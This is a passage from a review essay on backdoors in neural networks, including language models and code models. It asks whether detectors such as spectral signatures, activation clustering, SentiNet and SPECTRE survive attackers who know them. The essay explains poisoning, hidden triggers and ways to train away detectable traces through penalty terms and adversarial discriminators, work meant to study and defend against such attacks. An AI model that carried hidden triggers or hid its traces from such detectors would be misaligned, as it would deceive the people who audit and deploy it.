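# Can attribution-based backdoor detectors be evaded by an adversary who knows the detector?

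## What a backdoor is, and what an adversary can know and control

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that changes the model's output when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and leaves its other behaviour unchanged. For example, an image classifier, a neural network that sorts photographs into classes, might handle ordinary pictures of birds, ships and automobiles as well as any comparable network does, but output "automobile" whenever a small patch is added to a picture, whatever the picture shows. The patch is the trigger, and automobile is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive.

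Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built one of the first backdoored networks, a classifier of American road signs that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a certain sticker. They define a backdoored network as one that reaches the accuracy a user requires on a held-out validation set before accepting a model, but whose output differs from an honestly trained network's on every input that contains the trigger. Validation misses the backdoor because the validation images do not contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

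Attackers usually plant a backdoor through poisoned samples, which are training examples they have altered, and they need few of them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. With 250 poisoned samples in one class, the networks misclassified about 90% of test images containing the trigger. They still classified 92 to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, the same as a network trained on clean data.

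A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, an input with a small perturbation that makes a network without a backdoor err. An adversarial example requires the attacker to find a perturbation that suits the network or the particular input. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) points out that a backdoor attacker can choose any convenient trigger but needs some influence over the training. Language models can have backdoors too. The trigger is then often a phrase, and the hidden behaviour may be gibberish, compliance with requests that the model would otherwise refuse, or the harmful conduct of a sleeper agent, a language model trained to behave well until a condition is met.

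### What a detector examines

A detector can examine a training set, a finished model or a single input, and the defender needs different things in each case. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) sorts defences along these lines.

Only someone who holds the training data can check whether it is poisoned, and that is usually whoever trains the model. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, looks for samples that the network processes oddly, discards them and trains again. Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, requires no trusted data. That was new in 2018, when some rival defences for handwritten-digit classifiers relied on 10,000 to 60,000 verified images. The spectral-signature method of Tran and colleagues requires an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples.

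A defender who downloads a finished model typically has no training set to inspect, so they have to check the model itself for a backdoor. This requires access to the weights (the numbers set during training), or at least the ability to query the model, and usually some clean inputs for comparison. The defender has to decide whether the model is backdoored without having seen the trigger.

When a model is already in use, the defender has to decide whether each new input contains a trigger. If one does, the defender has an example of the trigger to examine. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) checks one image at a time and needs only the model and a stock of clean test images. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) assumes a defender who has the weights and a small trusted set, meaning samples on which the model behaves normally,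 but no training data and no labels for new inputs. Speed also matters, because a detector in a self-driving car is of little use if its answer comes after the car has acted on the input.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, note that an attacker who edits a saved copy of the weights may leave no clear sign in the training data, so a clean training set does not guarantee that the model a user receives is free of backdoors. Blocking one triggered input also leaves the backdoor in the model.

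### Which detectors count as attribution-based

Attributing a model's output means dividing responsibility for it among the things that produced it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that take one output and score each feature of the input (a pixel or a word), each training sample, or each internal component of the model (a neuron or a layer).

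A saliency map gives each pixel a score. One way to compute the map is to cover parts of the picture with grey squares and record how much the prediction changes. Another is to take the magnitude of the gradient, |∂f(x)/∂x|, where x is the input and f(x) is the model's score for the class. This measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each pixel. For the bird that the classifier calls an automobile, the map should be brightest on the patch, and SentiNet relies on this.

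Scores for training samples instead measure how the output would have changed had a given sample been missing from the training set. The direct method is to remove the sample, retrain the model and compare the outputs, which requires one training run per sample. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, approximate this change without retraining, using gradients and the curvature of the loss (the error that training minimises). Keenan and colleagues adapt them to what they call functional attribution, which measures how far trusted examples account for an output through shared model parameters.

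These scores are weaker evidence about causes than the word "attribution" suggests. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score input features, most such methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. These associations are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that seldom hold, so a bright patch on a saliency map may point to a trigger but doesn't prove there is one.

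Spectral signatures and activation clustering are not attribution methods in this strict sense, because they do not identify which pixels or training samples produced an output. They are statistics on representations, the vectors of activations that a model computes for inputs at a given layer. They depend on latent separation, the tendency of poisoned and clean samples of one class to form separate groups of representations. It still makes sense to group them with saliency maps and influence functions, because all four rely on a trace that the backdoor leaves inside the model, and an adversary can evade any of them by making that trace look ordinary. Even this broader sense of "attribution-based" excludes detectors that use only outputs, such as STRIP, a 2019 method that perturbs an input and measures the uncertainty of the resulting predictions.

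### What the adversary can touch

An input-only adversary can alter only what the model receives once it is in use. For example, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition checks in the second half of 2020, by people who used masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. Such an adversary cannot plant a backdoor, because that requires influence over training. But they can print an adversarial patch, which controls the output of a clean network much as a trigger controls that of a backdoored one, or they can use a backdoor that somebody else has planted.

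A data-only adversary controls some of the training data, while the victim trains the model. Chen and colleagues consider a malicious data curator, a crowd worker or a compromised data source. An adversary can target language models through the public web, where anyone can publish text that a developer may later collect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. With 100 documents the attack failed. Only some data-only adversaries can choose the labels of their samples. Guo and colleagues think false labels put the attacker at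 risk, because a defender who looks through the training set can easily spot them.

The training-control adversary runs the training process. An adversary can gain this control when a user pays an outside firm to train a network, or downloads a trained one and adapts it to a new task (Gu et al., 2017). The adversary can then alter the data, change the training procedure or set the weights by hand. Adapting the model does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) assumes an adversary who also corrupts the evidence available to a detector, by training the network to produce a false saliency map along with the false label. A user who outsources training or downloads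 a model cannot inspect the original training set and has to rely on detectors that examine the model or its inputs.

### Knowing the detector and being able to act on it

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sets out NIST's taxonomy, which classifies attackers separately by their capabilities and their knowledge. In the classification by knowledge, attackers range from those who can at most query the system to those who know its data, architecture and settings. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the detector it will face, belongs at the well-informed end.

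Well-informed adversaries can therefore differ greatly in what they control. Chou and colleagues consider an adversary who knows SentiNet in full detail but can only shape the object that appears in the picture. Tran and colleagues' adversary knows the network's architecture and the training algorithm but can change only the data. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, give their adversary control of the training algorithm as well, so the adversary can build knowledge of the detector into the training objective. If an attacker who controls only data learns that the defender clusters activations, they can just choose samples and hope that someone else's training run blurs the clusters. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, observed that nearly all earlier attacks on latent separation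 had assumed control of training, which left open whether an attacker who controls only data could succeed.

Early evaluations mostly ignored the adversary's knowledge. Tan and Shokri complained in 2019 that existing backdoor defences implicitly assumed an attacker unaware of the detector. That assumption can hide weaknesses. In the related field of adversarial examples, NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who designed adaptive attacks against 13 published defences and got past all of them. A detection rate measured against an attacker who was not trying to hide depends as much on that attacker as on the detector.

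### How researchers measure success

Five measures recur in the experiments. Two of them concern filtering a training set, and Qi and colleagues named these the "elimination rate" and the "sacrifice rate".

| Measure | What it is | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output | Any attack or defence |
| Clean accuracy | Share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly | Any attack or defence |
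| Elimination rate | Share of poisoned samples that a filter removes | Training sets |
| Sacrifice rate | Share of clean samples that the filter removes along with them | Training sets |
| AUROC | Probability that a detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Inputs |

Papers define the attack success rate slightly differently. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class, while Abbasi and colleagues' formula averages over the whole test set. With ten classes of equal size, the second definition gives even a clean network a success rate near 10%, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class.

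A defence can have a high elimination rate and still fail, because the remaining poison may be enough to install the backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor a language model, a filter that catches 750 out of 1,000 still leaves enough for the attack to work. Tan and Shokri therefore also report the attack success rate after the defender has filtered the data and retrained. Filtering also removes clean data. The spectral-signature method removes 1.5 times as many samples from every class as the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned. On CIFAR-10, if the defender assumes at most 250 poisoned samples, the method removes 375 samples from each of the ten classes. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned samples, it also discards 3,500 clean ones, or 7% of the clean data.

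AUROC has the advantage of not depending on where the defender sets the alarm threshold, but it does not show how many false alarms a working threshold would cause. That number matters a great deal when triggers are rare. Chou and colleagues reported that SentiNet caught 96.22% of attacks on average and correctly passed 95.36% of clean images. If 100 images in a million carried a trigger, a detector with those rates would catch about 96 of them and raise about 46,000 false alarms.

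### Three views of the trace

Tran and colleagues argued in 2018 that the signature a backdoor leaves is hard to remove. A trigger by itself strongly indicates the label, so training favors amplifying that signal, and the amplified signal makes the poisoned samples detectable. They saw this as a barrier to designing attacks, because an attacker who wanted to avoid detection would have to stop ordinary training from creating the signature.

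A year later, Tan and Shokri argued the opposite, that an adversary can train a model not to leave any trace they know about. Whatever statistic the defender computes on the representations, the adversary can penalise the difference it measures between triggered and clean inputs until the detector can't distinguish them.

Keenan and colleagues accept this criticism of detectors that rely on representations, and conclude that defenders need a different kind of signal. They work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produced by unusual internal processing, without needing to understand that processing. They propose measuring which parameters an output depends on and checking whether trusted examples depend on the same ones. They argue that a backdoor may imitate normal activations, but to leave ordinary behaviour intact, it must lie largely in directions of the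 parameter space that ordinary behaviour hardly uses.

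## The view that a backdoor must leave a trace

The argument for a trace starts from how strong the trigger must be. For a backdoored classifier to label a picture of a bird "automobile", the trigger patch must outweigh the feathers, the beak and nearly everything else in the picture. It must do the same for ships, frogs and any other picture the attacker might use. Tran and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes the patch strong enough because only the patch predicts the label in the poisoned samples.

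Chen and colleagues give another reason why triggered inputs should be distinguishable from genuine members of the target class. The network classifies a real automobile by its wheels and windows, but it classifies a triggered bird as an automobile by the features of a bird together with a patch. The network can't discard the bird features, because it still has to distinguish ordinary birds from automobiles. Nothing in its training requires it to separate one kind of automobile from another, so the largest division within the "automobile" class should be between clean and poisoned samples.

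There is good evidence that networks learn triggers as free-standing signals. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned a traffic-sign classifier with 200 images from a single class, which made up 0.5% of the training data. Although these images showed the trigger on only one kind of sign, it sent 54.6% of images from all classes to the target class. When Tang and colleagues pasted the trigger onto random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target. They call this dominance, meaning that the trigger largely determines the representation, whatever else the image contains.

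Attacks that leave the labels correct also support this view. If a poisoned image of an automobile is labeled "automobile", the network can recognize it by the wheels without learning the patch. Guo and colleagues describe early attacks that compensated for this by adding strong patterns to 20 to 30% of the target class. But they also describe a 2021 attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time after altering only 0.5% of the class, so attackers now need far less poisoned data.

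The argument shows why ordinary training tends to keep the two groups apart, but not that it must do so or that the distance between them will be large enough to notice. Tran and colleagues could work out mathematically how large that distance has to be.

### Spectral signatures

The spectral-signature method tests whether the representations of one class stretch unusually far in some direction. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and then takes the classes one at a time. For each image xᵢ in the class, they record its representation R(xᵢ) at a late layer and subtract the class average R̄. They then find the direction v along which these centred vectors vary most. (In the language of linear algebra, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred vectors.) Each image's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

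τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The defender discards the images with the highest scores and retrains from scratch.

Detection depends on both the learned representation and the choice of direction. Tran and colleagues tried the same procedure on raw pixels and found the signal too weak to detect. They also tried simpler statistics on the representations, such as each vector's length or its component along a random direction, but the values for clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily.

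Their main lemma gives a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the fraction of the class that is poisoned, let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of the clean and the poisoned images, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Then the two groups are separable if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The clean and poisoned images are "separable" if there is a cut-off on the distance from the average along v such that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean images fall above it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned images fall below it. In a class of 4,750 clean and 250 poisoned images, where ε = 0.05, a defender using that cut-off would miss at most 12 poisoned images and wrongly flag at most 237 clean ones.

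The proof rests on what happens to the variance when two groups are mixed. Write Δ for the difference between the two averages. The covariance of the whole class is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms are the ordinary spread within each group. The last is the extra spread from the groups having different centres. It lies entirely along Δ and equals ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². If it is large enough, the direction of greatest variance must point roughly along Δ. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how many images fall on the wrong side of the cut-off, because at most σ²/t² of a group can lie further than t from its own average in a given direction.

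With ε = 0.05, the squared gap must be at least 120σ², so the gap must be about 11σ. This adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 120σ² = 5.7σ² of variance along Δ. No direction had more than σ² before, so the defender will almost certainly find it. A gap of 2σ adds only 0.05 × 0.95 × 4σ² = 0.19σ². Suppose genuine automobiles already have a variance of σ² in another direction, such as from red to white, and only half that along Δ. Then v follows the color, and the method ranks automobiles by how red they are. Even a defender who knew the right direction would struggle. If both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ along it, a cut-off halfway between their centres catches about 210 of the 250 poisoned images but also flags about 750 clean ones.

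The factor ε(1 − ε) also shows why a small fraction of poisoned data is hard to find. With 1% of the class poisoned, the lemma requires a gap of more than 24σ.

This is a sufficient condition, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants. Their finite-sample version requires a number of images that grows in proportion to the representation's dimension divided by ε. In a later replication on CIFAR-10, the representations had 4,096 dimensions, nearly as many as the number of images in a class. The lemma therefore explains why the method might work on such data but does not guarantee that it will.

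The method worked very well in practice. Tran and colleagues report that the top singular value, which measures the total spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613 when they added poisoned airplanes to the "bird" class, and from 1,017 to 1,884 when they added poisoned cars to the "cat" class. The shifts in the class averages fit 500 poisoned images, not 250, and imply gaps of roughly 4σ and 5.6σ. With that many poisoned images, the lemma guarantees success only for a gap of about 8σ, so the method can succeed with a much smaller gap.

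The main experiments covered eight backdoors, each planted with 250 and then with 500 poisoned images. With 250, the attack success rate before cleaning ranged from 74.2% to 99.8%. After one round of removal and retraining, it was within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistakes. The filter worked best on the most effective backdoors, removing every poisoned image where the attack had succeeded at least 97.9% of the time. For the weakest backdoor, which had succeeded 74.2% of the time, it left 57 of the 250 images, but these were too few to keep the backdoor working, and the success rate after retraining was 2%. This is about the best evidence there is for the view that a trigger's strength makes it easier to detect. The method also worked on a more varied target class. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of "pets" and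 added poisoned images of automobiles, the filter removed all the poisoned images.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) re-tested spectral signatures three years later, with less encouraging results. The test used CIFAR-10, a network built to match the original, and a single-pixel trigger. With 500 poisoned images, spectral signatures cut the attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate barely changed, from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the filter had removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones. Different triggers may explain part of the disagreement. Tran and colleagues used crosses and L-shapes as well as single pixels, and they mention two single-pixel backdoors that 250 images were not enough to plant reliably.

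### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues look for two groups of activations, rather than the single direction that Tran and colleagues look for. They take the activations of the last hidden layer for every training sample and sort them by label. Distances become uninformative in spaces with very many dimensions, so before clustering they reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which re-describes data as a combination of statistically independent sources. They then run k-means clustering with k = 2, which places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

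K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one is poison. The quickest way is to compare their sizes. In the experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. The defender can also use the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the other one. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlap slightly.

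In the most reliable test, which Chen and colleagues call exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and then has it classify the samples in that cluster. If the samples are automobiles, the new network should mostly label them "automobile", but if they are birds with a patch, it should label them "bird" because it has never seen the patch. The defender divides the number of samples that keep their label by the number that go to the most common other class, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. In the experiments, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5. This step is the part of activation clustering closest to attribution in the strict sense, because the defender removes training samples, retrains, and observes what changes.

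On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering separated clean from poisoned samples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. Accuracy was 100% on road signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was a signature at the end of the text. It stayed near 100% when Chen and colleagues merged several digits into one class or drew the poison from several classes at once. They also repaired a digit classifier by giving the poisoned samples their correct labels and continuing training. This took 14 passes through those samples, compared with 80 passes through the full data for training from scratch.

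But these experiments used a lot of poison, between 10 and 33% of the target class. Later tests by other groups gave conflicting results. Tang and colleagues set the method to catch 95% of ordinary backdoors in traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 classifiers and recorded no false positives. Hayase and colleagues found that it failed against the single-pixel trigger, leaving an attack success rate of 82% with 500 poisoned images and 90% with 250. Hayase and colleagues' figures probably make the method look worse than it is, because they told the defender which cluster to suspect but removed only a random selection from it.

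Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knew the method but controlled only the data. They saw no obvious way for such an attacker to evade it, and called for more research.

### Finding weaker traces

Both methods examine each class in isolation. SCAn, the detector that Tang and colleagues propose, compares classes with one another. It treats a representation as the sum of two parts,

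r = μ + e,

where μ is the identity of the class and e is variation that has nothing to do with it. In face recognition, μ would stand for the person and e for the pose, the lighting and the expression. If people turn their heads and smile in much the same ways, e has the same distribution for everyone, and the defender can estimate it from a small set of clean images. SCAn then tests, for each class, whether one identity explains the representations or whether two identities fit much better. A contaminated class needs two.

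Tang and colleagues developed SCAn after finding that an attacker who could change only the training data could blur the two clusters with a trigger that works on only one class of images. When the detectors were set to catch 95% of cases of that attack on traffic signs, SCAn had a false-positive rate of 0.15% and activation clustering had a rate of 77.5%. In one experiment, SCAn needed a set of clean images only 0.3% the size of the dataset. It began to miss contaminated classes when the attacker planted eight or more triggers with different targets, although a larger clean set helped.

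SPECTRE, by Hayase and colleagues, addresses the problem in the worked example, where natural variation hides the direction that separates the groups. In their experiments, clean images varied enormously along a few directions, but the poisoned images differed from them along a direction in which clean images hardly varied. SPECTRE estimates the average and covariance of the clean images with robust statistics, which a small share of bad data can't distort much. It then rescales the space so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening.

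Suppose again that the gap is 2σ and ε = 0.05, and that clean images have a standard deviation of only 0.1σ along Δ. After whitening, the gap is 20 standard deviations. It adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 400 = 19 units of variance along a direction where the clean images have one unit, so the trace that was lost in the noise is now the most prominent feature of the class.

Estimating the covariance reliably in 4,096 dimensions would require far more than 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first reduces the representations to at most about a hundred dimensions. It picks the number of dimensions that makes the remaining outliers stand out most. No fixed number worked in every experiment. SPECTRE also uses an outlier score that can combine evidence from several directions when the poison doesn't line up along a single one.

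That flexibility helps when an attacker divides the poisoned images into groups with different triggers and applies all the triggers at once at test time. With three single-pixel triggers and 250 poisoned images in total, SPECTRE removed 245 of them. Without whitening it removed none, and with whitening using the ordinary covariance it removed 119. Across all the single-pixel attacks, including those with only 125 poisoned images, the attack success rate after retraining was 0.2% or less. These results weaken the case against a trace, because in most of the experiments where spectral signatures failed, the trace was present but the detector was checking the wrong direction. However, the results depend on the defender having a reasonable estimate of the amount of poison.

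### Saliency maps

Detectors based on saliency maps look for the trigger in the input itself. The map that SentiNet uses comes from Grad-CAM, a method that works from a late layer of an image classifier instead of from the pixels. That layer contains a number of feature maps, which are coarse grids recording where in the picture the network has found a particular feature. To explain the score y for a class, Grad-CAM gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight,

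αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

where Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight is the average effect on the score of slightly strengthening that feature. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose one feature map responds to the patch and has a weight of 0.8 for "automobile", while another responds to feathers and has a weight of −0.3. A cell that contains only the patch gets a value of 0.8, and one that contains only feathers gets −0.3, which is then set to zero. The heatmap is therefore bright on the patch and dark on the bird.

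The wheels of a real automobile are also bright in an attribution map, so a bright region is not suspicious in itself. SentiNet therefore pastes the region onto other pictures and tests whether the model's predictions change. Chou and colleagues divide the process into four steps.

1. *Class proposal.* SentiNet cuts the image into segments, runs the classifier on each one, and notes the classes it predicts most confidently apart from the class of the whole image. For the bird with a patch, "bird" should be among them.
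2. *Mask.* It computes the Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class, keeps the parts above 15% of the maximum, and subtracts the regions that also support the proposed classes. This removes any part of the bird that the first heatmap had included.
3. *Pasting.* It pastes the remaining region onto a set of clean test images and counts how many the classifier now assigns to the suspect class. A large region could change the prediction simply by covering the object, so SentiNet also pastes random noise of the same shape and records how confident the classifier remains.
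4. *Boundary test.* Each input now has two numbers, the share of images fooled and the average confidence under noise. SentiNet fits a curve around the values that clean inputs produce and flags any input that lies too far outside it.

A trigger scores high on both measures because it changes most predictions while covering little of the picture. SentiNet can draw the boundary without examples of attacks.

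SentiNet's average detection rates, both above 95%, come from five tests, only three of which involved a backdoor. The other two used adversarial patches on a clean network. Two of the backdoor tests used the same face-recognition network and trigger with different noise patterns, and SentiNet caught 99.2% of the attacks in both. The third, which was the closest of the five to a real hazard, used a road-sign detection network whose trigger was a yellow flower on a stop sign. In that test, SentiNet caught 85.0% of the attacks and passed 86.9% of the clean images. Chou and colleagues attributed these lower rates to the heatmap's resolution. The road-sign network's grid had 12 × 12 cells, compared with 16 × 16 for the face-recognition network, so the masks probably included parts of the sign around the flower.

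SentiNet did much better when Tang and colleagues ran it on a different traffic-sign classifier. When set to catch 95% of ordinary triggers, it raised false alarms on 0.08% of clean images. It is slow, taking about five seconds per image with standard software, though Chou and colleagues estimated that better code would cut this to 2.5 seconds. They also tested SentiNet against attackers who knew how it worked, and reported that suppressing the heatmap made the attack less effective.

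*Februus* (2019) describes a defence that removes the suspicious region without first deciding whether the input is an attack. It cuts out the part of the image that may be a trigger, restores the picture, and passes it to the classifier. A picture of a bird with a trigger should become an ordinary picture of a bird, and a clean picture of an automobile should still look like an automobile after a wheel has been removed and restored. In tests on three kinds of vision task, this reduced attack success rates from 100% to nearly zero with no loss of performance on clean inputs. This avoids the problem of false alarms, since repairing a clean image does little harm.

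### What each detector assumes

| Detector | What it measures | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Spread of a class along its direction of greatest variance | Poisoned samples differ enough from clean ones to determine that direction; the defender can bound their number |
| Activation clustering | Two clusters in the last hidden layer | The main division within the class is between clean and poisoned samples; the poison is the smaller part |
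| SCAn | Whether a class needs one identity or two | Clean samples vary in the same way in every class; the defender has some clean data |
| SPECTRE | Outliers after whitening | Clean representations are roughly bell-shaped; poisoned ones differ in some direction that survives the reduction; the defender can bound their number |
| SentiNet | Whether a salient region changes the labels of other images | The trigger is small, in one piece, and works on most images; Grad-CAM finds it |
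| *Februus* | Nothing; it replaces the region | The trigger occupies a region that the defence can find and restore |

These assumptions are not equally safe. SentiNet relies partly on the attacker wanting a trigger that works on any picture. Such a trigger will still work when the defender pastes it onto another picture, and an attacker who wants to avoid this has to accept a less useful trigger. The assumption that the trigger is small and in one piece is less safe, because it holds for stickers and patches but not, for example, for a faint wave pattern across the whole image. Hayase and colleagues used such patterns to plant backdoors with 125 poisoned images, and the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time.

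The four detectors that use representations rely on a by-product of ordinary training. An attacker wants the network to classify the bird as "automobile", but ordinary training also tends to leave the bird's representation far from those of real automobiles. This distance has been dependable in many experiments, but an attacker who removed it would lose nothing they wanted from the backdoor.

### Re-tests on models of code

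Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers trained between 2018 and 2021. Language models for code provide a different setting for testing detectors, since attackers can poison public repositories and a trigger can be a line of code that does nothing. Detectors did poorly in early tests. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), activation clustering found fewer than 35% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged more than 10% of the clean ones, while spectral signatures found fewer than 10% of the poisoned samples. These results held for both an existing attack and the new one the paper introduced.

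Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, asked whether such failures were due to the method or to its settings. They used models that write a one-sentence summary of a Python function. When the trigger was present, the backdoored model always wrote the same sentence, saying the function was safe. They tested three kinds of trigger: the same snippet or name every time ("fixed"), snippets generated at random from a grammar ("grammatical"), and changes tailored to the surrounding code ("adaptive", though not adapted to the detector). Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

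They tried 28 configurations of spectral signatures, varying the number of directions, the model that computes the representations, and the share of data removed. The table shows the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, first with the settings from earlier studies and then with the best of the 28.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% → 0% | 98% → 28% | 100% → 42% |
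| Grammatical | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 99% |
| Tailored | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39% → 14% |

So the trace was often there when the usual settings missed it, as it had been for SPECTRE. But the right-hand figures overstate what a defender could achieve, because Le and colleagues picked the best configuration by measuring the success rate of a backdoor they had planted themselves. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so couldn't make that measurement.

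They suggest choosing the number of directions according to how much poison the defender expects. At a poisoning rate of 1%, configurations with ten or more directions left an average success rate of 10.8%, while those with one to three left 97.8%. This fits the lemma, because a small amount of poison adds little variance along the separating direction, which may then rank tenth or twentieth instead of first. At higher rates, fewer directions did slightly better, but the margins were smaller than the uncertainty in the averages.

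The trace also depended on which model the defender used to look for it. The fixed trigger still worked 100% of the time in every configuration that used representations from CodeT5 (2021). With the older CodeBERT, the best configuration reduced its success rate to 42% at the highest poisoning rate. The poisoned samples that CodeBERT missed were longer and more complex than those it caught, while those that CodeT5 missed were shorter and simpler. In both cases, the directions of greatest variance seem to have reflected ordinary properties of code as well as the trigger.

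Le and colleagues also found that the elimination rate was a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived. Across all configurations, its rank correlation with the success of the defence was only 0.31. The share of the remaining data that was clean correlated much more strongly, at 0.76, but calculating it requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

The most recent model they tested was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, larger than the other two but still tiny by current standards. At a poisoning rate of 1%, where the best settings had removed every backdoor from the older models, the usual settings left the fixed and grammatical triggers working 100% of the time and the tailored trigger 25% of the time. Using 50 directions reduced the grammatical trigger to 50% and the tailored trigger to 12.5%, but had no effect on the fixed trigger. In every one of these runs, the filter removed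 most of the poison and left data that was more than 99.9% clean, but the remaining poison was enough to keep the fixed trigger working every time.

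## The view that any known signal can be trained away

Most of the backdoors described so far came from ordinary training, which does nothing to hide them. A detector computes a number from the model, such as the spread of a class along one direction or the brightness of a heatmap over the trigger. An attacker who controls the training and knows what the detector computes can add that number to the loss that training minimises. The network then learns to keep the number low in the same way that it learns to label images correctly.

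### A penalty for being detectable

Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce a loss. For an ordinary backdoor the loss is L_task, which is high when the network mislabels a clean image or fails to output the target class for a triggered one. The adaptive attacker minimises

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λP(θ),

where P is high when the detector would notice the backdoor and λ sets how much weight that has. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary backdoor. If λ is very large, the network may hide the trigger so thoroughly that it stops responding to it.

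Against spectral signatures, P could be the squared gap between the average representations of the clean and poisoned images in the target class. The attacker only needs to shrink the gap until some natural variation, such as color, outweighs it.

Against SentiNet, P could be the brightness of the heatmap over the trigger. The formula stays the same because a heatmap, like a representation, is a function of the weights. Gradient descent requires only a measure of how P changes when each weight changes slightly. Some detectors don't provide this directly. K-means, for example, assigns each point entirely to one cluster or the other, so the attacker needs a smooth substitute, such as the distance between the two groups. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) extends the attack to explanation methods that use only the model's outputs.

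The two terms need not conflict, because many settings of the weights give the same outputs by different internal routes. With representations, the terms can even reinforce each other. If a bird image with the trigger had exactly the same representation at some layer as a real automobile image, the later layers would have to output "automobile".

An attacker can also manipulate saliency maps. Training images fix the model's scores for those images but hardly constrain how the scores would change if the pixels moved in directions that don't produce natural pictures, and the gradient depends on those directions too. Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 that a manipulated model with an alternative explanation always exists. They were studying fairwashing, in which a company hides a model's discrimination from an auditor who relies on explanations. According to a survey, *Fairness of Explanations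 in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), such results limit what any after-the-fact explanation method can guarantee, though audits that rely on explanations may still be useful in practice.

The attacker can't penalise the trigger's effect on the output, because without it there is no backdoor. So the argument only covers signals that a working backdoor doesn't need. It also assumes that the attacker knows the signal, or something close to it, and controls the training.

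### Making the representations alike

A penalty aimed at one detector may leave a trace that another can find. Tan and Shokri wanted a penalty that would work against any detector that compares representations, so they added a second network, called a discriminator. It receives a representation and guesses whether the input contained the trigger. The two networks train against each other. The discriminator tries to reduce its error, L_D, while the classifier minimises

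L_task − λL_D,

which rewards it for labelling images as the attacker wants and for making the discriminator wrong.

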